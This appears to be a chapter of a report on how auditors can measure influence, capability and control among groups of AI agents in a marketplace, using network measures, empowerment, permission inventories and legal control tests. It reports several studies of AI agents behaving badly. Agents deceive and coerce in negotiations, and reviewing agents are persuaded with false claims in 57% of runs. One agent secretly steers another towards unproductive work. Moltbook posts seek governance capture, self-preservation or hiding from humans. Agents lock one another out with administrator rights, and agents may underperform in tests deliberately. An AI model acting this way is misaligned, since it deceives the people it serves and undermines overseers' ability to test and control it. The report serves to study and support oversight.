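An auditor can't examine every relationship among thousands of agents. *Centrality* measures, which score each agent by its position in the interaction graph, can help the auditor decide where to look first.

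*Degree* is the number of other agents an agent is linked to. *Betweenness* counts the pairs of other agents whose shortest connection runs through the agent, so it detects go-betweens. *Eigenvector centrality* makes each agent's score proportional to the total score of its neighbours, so it detects agents with well-connected contacts.

Here are the scores for the marketplace of eight agents, with a link wherever one agent passes tasks to another.

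| Agent | Degree | Betweenness | Eigenvector centrality (H = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 4 | 12 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 0.67 |
| C, D and E (each) | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| F | 2 | 5 | 0.41 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |

Agent A uses the most compute but scores zero on every measure because it deals with no other agent. C has only one link, but its eigenvector centrality is higher than F's because that link is to H.

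These scores ignore the direction of the links. Tasks flow from H to B to F to G. If the auditor counts only routes that follow this direction, H's betweenness falls from 12 to zero, because tasks start at H and never pass through it. B and F score 2 each. Betweenness is therefore a poor way to find the source of the work, but it can still show which agents would cut others off if they failed.

The meaning of a link also depends on what the auditor records. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026), a study of Moltbook, draws a link from each commenting agent to the author it responds to. Many incoming links in that graph mean that an agent attracts a lot of attention, but in a graph of task assignments they mean that it takes a lot of orders.

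### When a well-connected agent is weak

Suppose two mills each have one lorry-load of flour to sell every day. Mill 1 can sell to Café 1 or to a bakery, and Mill 2 can sell to Café 2 or to the same bakery. The graph is a line:

Café 1 – Mill 1 – Bakery – Mill 2 – Café 2

The bakery's agent has the highest eigenvector centrality and the highest betweenness (4, compared with 3 for each mill). But three buyers want two loads of flour, and each café has only one supplier, so the cafés will bid high. If the bakery asks for a lower price, either mill can sell to its café instead. The bakery's position would improve if the cafés found flour elsewhere, even though its own links would stay the same.

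An auditor can deal with this by using centrality to draw up a shortlist, then checking what alternatives each listed agent's partners have.

### How much work an agent directs

H uses only 6% of the compute in the marketplace, but its tasks can reach every agent except A, either directly or through B and F. H and the agents it can reach hold 76% of the compute. That share would measure H's influence only if every agent that took a task from H used all its compute for H's tasks, but B, for example, gets only a quarter of its tasks from H.

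A more careful method divides each agent's hours by where its tasks came from:

1. **B** uses 160 hours. It spends 120 on its own tasks and 40 on tasks from H.
2. **C, D and E** use 360 hours, of which 180 go to their own tasks and 180 to tasks from H.
3. **F** uses 100 hours. Half go to its own tasks and half to tasks from B. A quarter of B's tasks come from H, so the auditor credits H with a quarter of those 50 hours, or 12.5, and B with the other 37.5.
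4. **G** uses 80 hours, half of them on tasks from F. The auditor divides these 40 hours in the same proportions as F's, which gives 20 to F, 15 to B and 5 to H.

H's total is its own 60 hours plus 40, 180, 12.5 and 5, or 297.5 out of 1,000.

| Agent | Share of compute held | Share of work directed |
|---|---|---|
| H | 6% | 29.75% |
| A | 24% | 24% |
| C, D and E together | 36% | 18% |
| B | 16% | 17.25% |
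| F | 10% | 7% |
| G | 8% | 4% |

H holds the least compute but directs the most work. If H turned out to be in the same group as C, D and E, that group would direct 47.75% of the work.

The 29.75% figure assumes that B and F pass on a representative mix of their own tasks and other agents' tasks. If B passed on only its own tasks, H's share would fall to 28%. If everything that B gave F and F gave G had started with H, the share would rise to 37%. An auditor whose logs record the parent agent for every task could trace the tasks instead of relying on this assumption.

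The method also gives all the credit to the agent that set the task. This seems reasonable if H specifies exactly what to do, but less so if H asks B to "find cheap flour" and B decides which mills to approach, what to offer and whom to trust.

### Telling influence from coincidence

To establish that H influenced other agents, an auditor has to find out what they would have done without H. Even a perfect record of who assigned each task isn't enough, because B might have done the same work for another customer.

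The easiest approach uses only the logs and checks whether one agent's actions help to predict another's. *Transfer entropy* measures how much the first agent's past reduces uncertainty about the second agent's next action, beyond what can be predicted from the second agent's own past. Suppose G raises its price on half of all days, and its past prices don't help to predict which days. The uncertainty is then one bit. If an auditor can use F's price from the day before to guess correctly 90% of the time, both when G raises its price and when it doesn't, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain. The transfer entropy from F to G is the difference, 0.53 bits.

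*CASPIAN* (2026), a system for detecting attacks that spread from agent to agent, applies a version of this separately to messages, shared memory, tools and code execution. This helps an investigator see how the influence travelled, as well as which agents it travelled between.

Prediction can still mislead. If F and G both follow the price of wheat and F gets the news a day earlier, F will seem to lead G even if they have never been in contact. The auditor can correct for this by including the wheat price in the calculation, but can't correct for a shared cause that nobody has thought of. Transfer entropy can also miss real influence. An agent that gives another the same order every day will score zero, because an order that never changes doesn't help predict anything.

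A second approach is to remove an agent and see what changes. An operator could suspend H for randomly chosen hours over several weeks and compare what B, C, D and E do with and without it. This gives better evidence of cause, because the hours are chosen independently of the wheat price and everything else. However, it could disrupt 220 hours of other agents' work a week and harm innocent customers. Short suspensions may also exaggerate H's importance, since its partners have no time to find other work. Longer suspensions would show what alternatives the partners have, but would do more damage. An accidental outage gives the operator some of the same evidence without further disruption, though if H failed because the whole marketplace was overloaded, the overload may also have affected the other agents directly.

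The operator can avoid most of this harm by changing messages instead of removing agents. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), a "message rerun" keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed and measures how one message changes the probability of each answer the receiving agent might give. If the model's provider doesn't reveal probabilities, an auditor can run the agent many times and count its answers.

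Suppose a buying agent chooses Mill 3 in 70 of 100 runs when a ranking puts Mill 3 first, and in 15 of 100 when the ranking puts it fifth. Moving Mill 3 from fifth to first then raises the rate at which the agent chooses it by 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11. The auditor runs this test on a copy of the agent, so no real customer is affected, but making the copy requires the agent's model, instructions and earlier messages. The test also measures only the immediate response, and an agent that ignores one message might still change its choice after twenty.

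An operator could run the same kind of trial in the live marketplace, for example by showing the ranking to a random half of buyers. This would capture later effects too, but it would leave the other half without information they may have paid for. Altering the ranking would be worse, because buyers would act on false information. An operator running such trials should ask for consent in the terms of entry, and delay or withhold messages instead of rewriting them.

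### Experiments with language-model agents

In *Inter-Agent Influence*, Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) told one agent in each pair to influence the other through persuasion, deception or coercion. They then compared the results with runs where that agent had no such instruction.

In one setting, two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their users. Without the instruction, the first assistant got its preferred slot in 2.7% of runs.

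| Instruction | Won preferred slot | Ended without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade | 36.3% | 34.9% |
| Deceive | 69.7% | 13.4% |
| Coerce | 53.5% | 44.7% |

The researchers also scored each result as 1 for the preferred slot, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for an undesirable one or no deal. Deception raised the average score by almost 0.3. Persuasion hardly changed it, because failed talks offset the wins. Coercion had the same problem. However, the coercion talks were limited to eight turns instead of 12, so the table probably overstates how often they would have failed with 12. An auditor who counted only wins would greatly overestimate how much the coercive agents gained.

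The results also depended on which agent was being persuaded. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often offered a compromise, which the persuading agent refused. Persuasion lowered the average score in five of the six pairings with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, but raised it in seven of the 12 pairings with other targets. This fits Emerson's view that power belongs to a relationship, and suggests that a single influence score for each agent would be unreliable.

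In another setting, two research agents shared a forum, and one secretly tried to steer the other towards an unproductive line of work. On average, this made the second agent 21 percentage points more likely to change direction. The increase was over 62 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to steer another copy of itself, while several other models had little or no detectable effect.

In the three remaining settings, one agent reviewed the other's requests, and every model tested could change some of the reviewer's decisions from rejection to approval. The persuading agents made false claims in 57% of these runs, despite instructions not to. Smith and colleagues therefore treat the main result as the effect of telling an agent to persuade, which may differ from the effect of honest persuasion.

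The experiments involved only pairs, so they can't show whether influence grows or fades along a chain like the one from H to G. They also measure what agents can do when someone tells them to exert influence, not how often agents try this in a real marketplace.

### Voting power

Removing agents one at a time can miss the influence of agents that can replace each other. If two ranking agents publish the same list, removing either one will hardly affect buyers. Each would appear to have almost no influence, although together they might steer the whole market.

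The *Shapley value* avoids this by adding the agents one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each agent adds. Each ranking agent comes first in half of the orders and gets all the credit in those, so each receives half the credit overall. The number of orders grows quickly, to about 3.6 million for ten agents, so researchers usually approximate the value. For example, *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) estimates how much a step in agents' joint reasoning influences the next by averaging over similar steps from many runs.

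Voting is a simple case. Suppose agents P, Q and R decide how to spend a shared fund. P has 50 votes, Q has 49 and R has 1, and a proposal needs 51. The *Shapley-Shubik index* counts how often each agent's votes bring the total to at least 51, across all the orders in which the three could join in support.

| Order of arrival | Running total | Deciding voter |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q, R | 50, 99 | Q |
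| P, R, Q | 50, 51 | R |
| Q, P, R | 49, 99 | P |
| Q, R, P | 49, 50, 100 | P |
| R, P, Q | 1, 51 | P |
| R, Q, P | 1, 50, 100 | P |

P decides in four of the six orders, so its power is 2/3. Q and R decide in one each, so each has 1/6. Q has 49 times as many votes as R but no more power, because either can complete a majority with P and the two together can't reach 51. If a proposal needed 52 votes instead, R would have no power.

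Hidden groups change the result. If one party ran both P and R, it would have 51 votes and could decide everything. If it ran Q and R instead, it would have 50 votes, the same as P, and each side would have half the power. The index also treats every order as equally likely. If P and Q never agreed, P could win only with R's vote, so R's power would be far greater than 1/6.

### Attention on Moltbook

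PropensityLabs' *Power Seeking Agents Are Winning on MoltBook* concludes that power-seeking agents have disproportionate influence on Moltbook. PropensityLabs used Google's Gemini model to identify which of the site's 1,000 most upvoted posts showed agents seeking power there. Gemini flagged 93 posts by 65 agents. Fifty-five of the posts were attempts at "governance capture", such as proposals to change the site's rules to give agents more authority. The rest involved seeking resources, autonomy or self-preservation, or hiding from humans.

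Flagged posts received about 1.5 times as many upvotes and about twice as many comments as the others. Their authors had about twice the karma (the site's reputation score) and 1.6 times as many followers. The 65 authors made up 0.52% of agents but received 64% of all upvotes on the platform.

That last figure depends heavily on how PropensityLabs chose the posts. Any agent that wrote one of the 1,000 most upvoted posts will have far more upvotes than a typical agent, whether or not it seeks power. Comparing flagged and unflagged posts within the 1,000 is fairer, but it can't show how power-seeking posts do in general, because the sample excludes those that got few upvotes.

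Much of the difference may be due to the popularity of one agent, Senator_Tommy, which wrote 23% of the flagged posts. The definition of power-seeking also included strategies for accumulating karma, which makes a link with karma less surprising. PropensityLabs doesn't report checking Gemini's judgements against any others.

Even if flagged posts really are more popular, upvotes are weak evidence of influence, partly because they can attract more upvotes. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment on a human platform in which a single upvote made further upvotes 32% more likely. The paper also reports that agents on Moltbook ignored advice to upvote good posts until the site made this an explicit step in the checklist they follow, so an upvote there may show only that an agent was following its checklist.

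If agents sought power after seeing power-seeking posts, that would be better evidence of influence. PropensityLabs looked for this but had found no sign of it when it published.

Studies of the whole site reach different conclusions about influence. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) finds that most agents have an eigenvector centrality near zero while a few score much higher, and suggests that these few agents drive behaviour on the platform. But centrality doesn't measure whether agents changed their behaviour. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tests for such changes and describes the result as "interaction without influence". Agents barely adapted to feedback or to the agents they dealt with, and no agent remained influential for long. These tests rely largely on agents' posts, so they could miss effects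 on what agents do elsewhere.

The clearest influence on Moltbook's agents came from the site itself. Agents regularly download its checklist and follow the steps, and Zerhoudi and colleagues traced sudden shifts in behaviour to changes in the site's instruction files. Daily posts halved after one redesign of the checklist in March. Whoever edited that file probably changed more agents' behaviour than any popular agent did, but would not appear in a graph of comments and upvotes.

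## Testing what an agent or a group can do

An agent's holdings and past influence don't show everything it could do. Suppose an agent on the flour website has a login that can cancel any delivery, but has never used it. The action log doesn't show this ability, and the measurement sheet lists the login as one credential among many. The four bakery agents' ability to divert a week's lorries is even harder to spot, because they have it only as a group. To find unused abilities, an auditor has to work out or test what agents could do if they tried.

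### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an agent could change what happens next. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what it later senses. Channel capacity is a term from communications engineering for the most information that a sender can reliably get through to a receiver. Here the action is the message sent and the later state of the world is the message received:

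Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them. "Max" means that the auditor uses the mix of actions that makes I(A; S) largest, even if the agent never behaves that way. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. One state gives 0 bits, two give 1 bit and eight give 3 bits.

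Taking the maximum lets empowerment count abilities the agent doesn't use. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. If the agent used all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be only about 0.08 bits, and the agent would look almost powerless. But its empowerment is 1 bit, because it can choose between two distinct effects. The unused login adds to an agent's empowerment in the same way as the hundredth action.

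The original definition counts only effects that the agent can sense, but an auditor cares about damage whether or not the agent notices it. So the auditor should choose which outcomes S includes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes a similar choice explicit, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future state count.

A poor choice of outcomes can make an empowerment figure meaningless. An agent that can set its profile picture to any of a million colours has about 20 bits of empowerment over the picture, while an agent that can only approve or block a £1 million payment has 1 bit. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that empowerment can favour influence over things that are irrelevant to every goal. It also compares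 empowerment with goal-based measures in random simulated environments, where the measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from goals instead. They define an agent's power as its ability to achieve a wide range of them, and write their measure in capitals as POWER. To calculate it, pick a goal at random, work out how well the agent could do from its current state if it made the best possible choices, and average the results over many goals:

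POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, R) − R(s)]

Here s is the current state and R is a goal, written as a reward for each state. V(s, R) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent can't change, and the fraction converts the total into an average per step.

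If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state scores 1/2 on average. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one averages 2/3, and one that can choose among three averages 3/4.

The score depends on which goals go into the average. Turner and colleagues note that even a dead end can have the highest POWER if the chosen goals reward reaching it. An auditor who is worried about theft and sabotage should therefore give those goals more weight than harmless ones, such as choosing a profile picture.

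### An account with two keys

Suppose the four bakeries have a joint account that pays out only if agents 1 and 4 both approve, each with its own key. If either agent does nothing, the money stays in the account whatever the other does. Together, they can choose whether the account pays out.

| | Possible outcomes | Empowerment | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 alone | No transfer | 0 bits | 1/2 |
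| Agent 4 alone | No transfer | 0 bits | 1/2 |
| Both together | Transfer or no transfer | 1 bit | 2/3 |

Measuring each agent separately and adding the results would give 0 bits for the pair, so an auditor has to treat the pair as a single agent that can use both keys.

Agent 1's score also depends on what agent 4 would do. If agent 4 approved everything, agent 1 could decide alone and would score 1 bit. If agent 4 approved half of all requests at random, agent 1 would score about 0.32 bits. A second key is therefore a weak safeguard if its holder is easy to persuade, as some reviewing agents were in Smith and colleagues' experiments.

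### Why these measures can't be calculated for a real marketplace

Both measures require the probability of every result of every action. Nobody has those probabilities for a marketplace full of other agents, and even with them, the calculation would be too large to carry out. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can take five actions at each step, which gives about 95 trillion sequences of 20 steps. An agent that writes text or code has far more than five options. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) calls channel capacity "notoriously expensive to compute", and researchers usually approximate it.

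*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates a version of empowerment from records of what agents read and did. A program learns to match each moment in a record with what the agent observed later, first without the agent's action and then with it. The more the action improves the matching, the higher the estimate. In simple puzzles, where the researchers could also calculate empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the calculated values. In games, web browsing and tool use, agents with higher estimates tended to do better at their tasks.

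This could help an auditor find the pivotal moments in a long log. But the estimate is based on what the agent did, so a login it never used would add nothing to the estimate.

POWER has the opposite problem, because it assumes the agent always finds the best plan. Turner and colleagues point out that some plan would have you buy the winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say you have the power to win the lottery. They suggest replacing the best possible plan with the best plan the agent knows. In one of their examples, an agent could reach five final states but doesn't know how to reach two of them. With random rewards between 0 and 1, its score falls from 5/6 to 3/4.

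An auditor can check separately what an agent is allowed to do, by listing its permissions, and what it is able to do, by testing it with its actual tools.

### Permission inventories

The measurement sheet already lists each agent's permissions. To turn that list into an inventory of abilities, the auditor starts with outcomes that would cause serious harm, writes down what each one requires, and looks for the smallest group of agents that has everything needed. For the bakery agents, the result might look like this:

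| Outcome | What it requires | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel one delivery | Login to the delivery schedule | Agent 2 |
| Hire a fleet of lorries | Authority to sign contracts | Agent 1 |
| Empty the joint account | Both payment keys | Agents 1 and 4 |
| Divert a week's lorries | Login, authority to sign, and code to change hundreds of bookings | Agents 1, 2 and 3 |

Agent 1 appears in three of the four rows, so removing its authority to sign and its payment key would prevent three of these outcomes.

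The inventory should record everything that a permission allows, not only its intended use. In one experiment, Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. The agents could use their administrator rights to do the work, but also to disable one another's accounts. In many runs, one agent ended the resulting dispute by locking the others out.

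An inventory can underestimate ability, because agents may obtain access that nobody gave them, for example by finding a software flaw or asking another agent for help. It can also overestimate ability, because an agent with a login to the delivery schedule may still be too unreliable to change hundreds of bookings without a mistake.

### Testing with the actual tools

To find out whether an agent can use its permissions, the auditor runs a copy of it in a replica of the marketplace. The copy has the same model, instructions, memory and tools, but uses dummy accounts. Testing the model alone could miss abilities that come from the tools. The auditor then sets a task, such as diverting ten imaginary lorries, and repeats it because agents don't behave the same way every time. Even if the copy fails all 30 attempts, its true success rate could be almost 10%. Agents may also do worse in a test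 than they could, whether deliberately or not, so a failure is weaker evidence than a success.

An operator often can't copy agents that belong to other companies, but it could post test jobs in the live marketplace, much as a shop hires mystery shoppers, if the terms of entry allow it. The jobs would have to be harmless, such as moving a token payment out of a dummy account with two keys.

Published test results are unlikely to show what a group of agents can do. Anderson reports in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that system cards, where developers describe their tests of a new model, include almost no tests of several agents together. The exceptions are some basic tests for Anthropic's Opus 5 and a simulated vending-machine business called Vending Bench Arena.

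### Signs that a group has gained an ability

Tomašev and colleagues suggest three signs that a network of agents is becoming more capable than its members. An auditor can look for all three, but each may have an innocent or trivial explanation.

| Sign | How to look for it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| The group solves tasks that no member can solve alone | Give the same tasks to the group and to each member | The group had more tokens or more attempts |
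| The group suddenly gets better at solving problems | Repeat a fixed set of tasks every month | A member switched to a better model, or the answers leaked |
| A dense sub-network stays together | Repeat community detection every week | The agents are regular customers |

To check for the second sign, the auditor needs to know how much results normally vary. If a group solves 12, 13 and 11 of 50 tasks in three successive months, chance alone would rarely take it above 18. A score of 31 in the fourth month would need an explanation, perhaps a new orchestrator that is better at assigning tasks. Tomašev and colleagues warn that groups may also improve gradually, so the auditor should watch for steady improvement as well as sudden jumps.

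A jump or a stable sub-network is mainly a reason to test the group against its members, because only that comparison can show that it can do something they can't.

### A fair comparison

A group of ten agents will often beat one agent simply because it does ten times as much work. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) tested this by giving single agents and groups the same number of reasoning tokens to answer multi-step questions. At 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 37.6% for agents working in sequence and 38.0% for agents that debated. Single agents scored best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except 100 tokens, which was too small for useful reasoning.

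They explain this with a result from information theory. If agents write their messages using only the information a single agent would have, the messages can't contain more about the answer than that information does, and may leave something out. The argument assumes that the single agent sees everything and makes full use of it, so groups can catch up when there is too much material for one agent to keep track of. It also wouldn't apply to the bakery agents, because each has information and access that the others lack.

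An auditor can separate these explanations by running the same task in four ways, with the same total number of tokens each time:

| Run | Set-up | What success suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Each member alone | Its own tools and the whole token budget | One member is enough |
| One agent with everything | All the members' tools and information | Pooled access is enough |
| Members apart | Their own tools, with no contact | More attempts are enough |
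| Members together | Their own tools, with contact | If the other three runs fail, coordination made the difference |

The run with members apart is easy to overlook. If each of ten agents has a 10% chance of solving a problem, there is a 65% chance that at least one will solve it, even if they never communicate. In the joint account example, only the second and fourth runs would succeed. The auditor would learn that the danger comes from access to both keys, and that a single agent with both would be just as dangerous.

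The auditor should count the tokens the agents actually use. Tran and Kiela found that with Gemini models, a single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the requested budget, while groups produced more because they called the model several times.

The auditor should also repeat the test with a deadline equal to the time the operator takes to notice an attack and respond. Using the same total number of tokens, 40 agents might finish in an hour what would take one agent 40 hours. If the operator takes a day to notice and respond, only the group would succeed.

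Groups can also do much worse than their combined knowledge would suggest. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were divided among them. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model were right about 85% of the time, but groups running other models were right only 17–36% of the time. An auditor who assumed that a group could use everything its members knew would have greatly overestimated what most of these groups could do.

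### Anthropic's search for software flaws

In its largest comparison between a coordinated group and independent agents, Anthropic had both search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. The coordinated group had 45 agents, each with its own virtual machine, the same instructions and access to a shared forum. These agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were genuine and new. Anthropic assigned the independent agents to particular sections of the code.

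| Claude Mythos Preview | Flaws found | Tokens | Flaws per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 agents with a forum | 266 | 27 million | 9.9 |
| Independent agents | 21 | 6.5 million | 3.2 |

Within the core directories to which Anthropic had assigned the independent agents, it judges that the coordinated and independent agents used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. The coordinated agents seem to have been three times as efficient overall, but about half of the flaws they found were outside those directories.

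A rough calculation suggests that the group may have had a modest advantage over the independent agents. Half of the 266 flaws it found is 133, or 4.9 per million tokens, even counting the tokens it spent searching elsewhere. The independent agents found 3.2 per million tokens, but that rate is based on only 21 flaws, so the difference could be due to chance.

Agents that could choose where to search found many flaws that the assigned agents had no chance to find, but the experiment doesn't show that they needed one another to find them. To test that, Anthropic would have to run 45 agents with the same freedom and number of tokens but no forum, which is the "members apart" run in the table above.

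Coordination may have helped, since the agents in the group built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic predicts that groups like this will eventually outperform uncoordinated searches. But the group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so anyone who wants to find as many flaws as possible would do well to use both methods.

The choice of task may also hide the benefits of coordination. Anderson argues that an agent can find a flaw in one piece of code without help, but a real attack may require several flaws in different places. One agent's discovery could prompt another to look for a similar flaw elsewhere, and they might then combine the two. An auditor who wants to know whether a group could carry out an attack should therefore test the whole attack, or at least a task whose steps depend on one another.

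Testing every combination of agents would be far too expensive. Even the marketplace of eight agents has 247 possible groups of two or more. The auditor could start with groups flagged in the permission inventory and those that already work together closely. C, D and E would be an obvious group to test, once with H and once without. If they could complete a dangerous task only with H's help, it would matter much more whether H was a member of their group or just a customer.

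## Establishing who controls a group

After learning what a group can do, an auditor should find out who could redirect or stop it. In the marketplace of eight agents, C, D and E share a payer and have two plausible controllers. The payer could cut off their funds tomorrow, and H, an agent that belongs to another firm, sets half their tasks. The auditor can divide control into separate powers and record who holds each one, rather than choosing between the two.

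### Six powers

Suppose the payer is a delivery company that rents servers from a hosting firm and hires a contractor to maintain the agents.

| Power | Who holds it over C, D and E | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Set goals | The delivery company | Standing instructions, and the order or contract behind them |
| Assign tasks | H for half; the agents themselves for the rest | Parent agent of each task in the log, and any tasks the agents refused |
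| Change prompts or weights | The contractor for prompts; the model provider for weights | Edit history, and a list of who can edit |
| Grant credentials | The marketplace operator for logins; the delivery company for its payment card | Issuers' records, including who can withdraw each credential |
| Pay | The delivery company | Bills, and the bank's list of who may move money |
| Stop | The delivery company and the hosting firm; the operator within its own marketplace | Administrator rights, and a shutdown drill |

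Having the right to use a power is different from being able to use it. The delivery company's contract may entitle it to shut the agents down, but if only the contractor has the administrator password, the company can't do so when the contractor is unavailable. An engineer who left the contractor last year may still have the password but no right to use it. A drill gives better evidence of the company's ability to shut the agents down than the contract does. The company switches C off for five minutes, and the auditor checks that C stays off and that D doesn't start a replacement.

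If the auditor can't name who holds a power, the table should show whether nobody holds it or the records are missing, because each case calls for a different response.

The answer to "Who controls them?" depends on the remedy, because different remedies need different powers. If C is attacking another company's systems, the regulator should call the hosting firm. To prevent a repeat, it needs the contractor to change the prompts. To cap compute, it has to impose the limit on the delivery company, which pays for the compute. None of these measures would stop H from giving the same tasks to other agents, so a regulator worried about the 29.75% of the marketplace's work that H directs has to deal with H's owner.

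### Legal tests of control

Courts and regulators have long had to decide who controls a company or a set of accounts. Four of their tests would give different answers for C, D and E.

| Test | Whom it would identify |
|---|---|
| Decisive influence (EU merger control) | The delivery company |
| Beneficial ownership (US anti-money-laundering law) | The people who own or run the delivery company |
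| Acting in concert (UK takeovers) | The delivery company and H's owner together, if they had an understanding |
| Aggregation of positions (US commodity trading) | The delivery company, and H's owner too if H controlled the agents' trading |

**Decisive influence.** The EU reviews large mergers under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 139/2004* (2004). Article 3 covers any rights, contracts or other means that "confer the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a firm (reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2002)711*). The Global Legal Post's *European Union* says that in practice this means being able to impose or block strategic decisions, for example by vetoing the budget or the appointment of senior managers. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) distinguishes positive control, the power to make such decisions alone, from negative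 control, where one shareholder alone can veto them.

An agent's strategic decisions might be its compute budget, its standing instructions and its choice of model. The delivery company can impose all three, and H can't impose or block any of them. H's owner might argue that it is only a customer, and it would probably be right under the EU test. Under a 1998 Commission notice, available on Lexploria, economic dependence could amount to control only in exceptional cases, where very important long-term supply agreements or credit came with structural links. A 2008 notice replaced it, according to the European Commission's *Mergers Notices and Guidelines*, though The Global Legal Post's guide still lists strong economic links as a possible source of control. If H's owner also hosted the three agents, that argument would be much weaker.

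This test is useful mainly because it treats the *possibility* of influence as control, so an administrator password counts even if nobody has used it. The requirement that control change "on a lasting basis" applies poorly to agents, since someone could take over an agent for 40 minutes and do a great deal of damage. Companies also have to notify the Commission of large mergers, but a contractor can change an agent's prompt without telling anyone.

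**Beneficial ownership.** Section 5336 of Title 31 of the US Code defines a company's beneficial owners as the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it, directly or indirectly. An auditor can likewise follow each chain of companies until it reaches a person. The substantial control test is also useful because it doesn't require shareholding, and nobody owns shares in an agent.

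The 25% threshold therefore has no obvious equivalent for agents. The test would also miss H, because setting tasks for a company's agents doesn't make someone its owner. Information about ownership may not exist either. *How to Count AIs* notes that many US states don't require limited liability companies to disclose their owners. In 2025, the Treasury also exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to the federal government.

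Under the UK's Takeover Code, anyone who acquires 30% of a listed company's votes must usually offer to buy the remaining shares. To stop investors from avoiding this rule by splitting a stake among friends, the Code adds together the holdings of people who are **acting in concert**, meaning that they cooperate to gain control under an agreement or understanding, even an informal one. It presumes that some parties, such as a company and its subsidiaries, are acting in concert unless they show otherwise.

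An auditor could save a lot of work with a similar presumption, treating agents with the same payer as one group until the payer proved that they were independent. But the Code still requires an agreement or understanding, and agents can coordinate without either. The sellers that matched prices through a public listings board in Anthropic's simulated market might well not meet that requirement.

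**Aggregation of trading positions.** The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how large a position one trader may hold in certain commodities. Its rule 150.4 requires traders to add up the positions in all accounts whose trading they control or in which they own at least 10%, counting each account in full rather than by their percentage. A trader may leave out a part-owned firm's positions if, among other conditions, the two develop their trading systems separately and neither knows the other's trading decisions.

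This is probably the best of the four approaches for an operator that wants to cap compute, because the CFTC can add up the accounts without proving bad intent or harm. The conditions for independence also carry over well, though two agents running on the same model with similar instructions would struggle to show that their systems were developed separately.

The same holding can count more than once. The delivery company would have 36% of the marketplace's compute. If H controlled the three agents' work, H's owner would have 42%, which is the same 36% plus H's own 6%. Adding the other four agents' shares would bring the total to 136%. This double counting is fine when checking each party against a cap, but it would make an index such as the HHI meaningless.

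All four tests also work only if the investigator already knows which accounts or companies exist, so the search for hidden groups has to come first.

### The Ooki DAO case

A *decentralised autonomous organisation* (DAO) is a group whose members make decisions by voting with digital tokens, and software usually carries out the results. It often has no office, directors or legal registration. The CFTC's case against Ooki DAO tested whether a court could hold such a group liable.

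The company bZeroX ran software that let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In August 2021 its founders, Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner, handed control of the software to a DAO. According to the CFTC, they told users that this would make it "enforcement-proof". In September 2022 the CFTC announced a $250,000 settlement with the company and its founders over illegal trading, and sued the DAO for carrying on the same business.

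The CFTC had nobody to hand the court papers to, so it sent them through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted a notice in its online forum. In December 2022 a federal judge in California ruled that this was adequate service and that the CFTC could sue the DAO as an unincorporated association, a legal category that also covers many clubs. No one came to court to defend the DAO, so in June 2023 the judge issued a default judgment that imposed a penalty of $643,542, banned the DAO from trading and ordered its website shut down.

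The case suggests that a court can act against a group even when control of it is dispersed. It also offers a practical way to decide who belongs. The CFTC treated token holders who had voted as the members, because voting was how they ran the business. CFTC Commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented, arguing that this theory had no legal basis and would discourage people from taking part in governance. The default judgment was against the DAO, so it didn't settle what each voter owed. In a separate lawsuit over a $55 million theft from the same software, another federal judge found it plausible in March 2023 that token holders were partners, which could make each of them liable for the whole loss.

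The case is a weaker precedent for groups of agents. Ooki's voters were people or firms that had chosen to take part, and they left a record of each vote. Agents that adjust to one another's prices don't vote, so they leave no such record. They also aren't legal persons, so a court would have to treat their principals as the members, and the principals may not know that the group exists. The same remedy may not work either. A court can order a hosting company to take down a website, but *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) points out that once someone deploys a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain), not even its author can recall it.

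### Control, cause and responsibility

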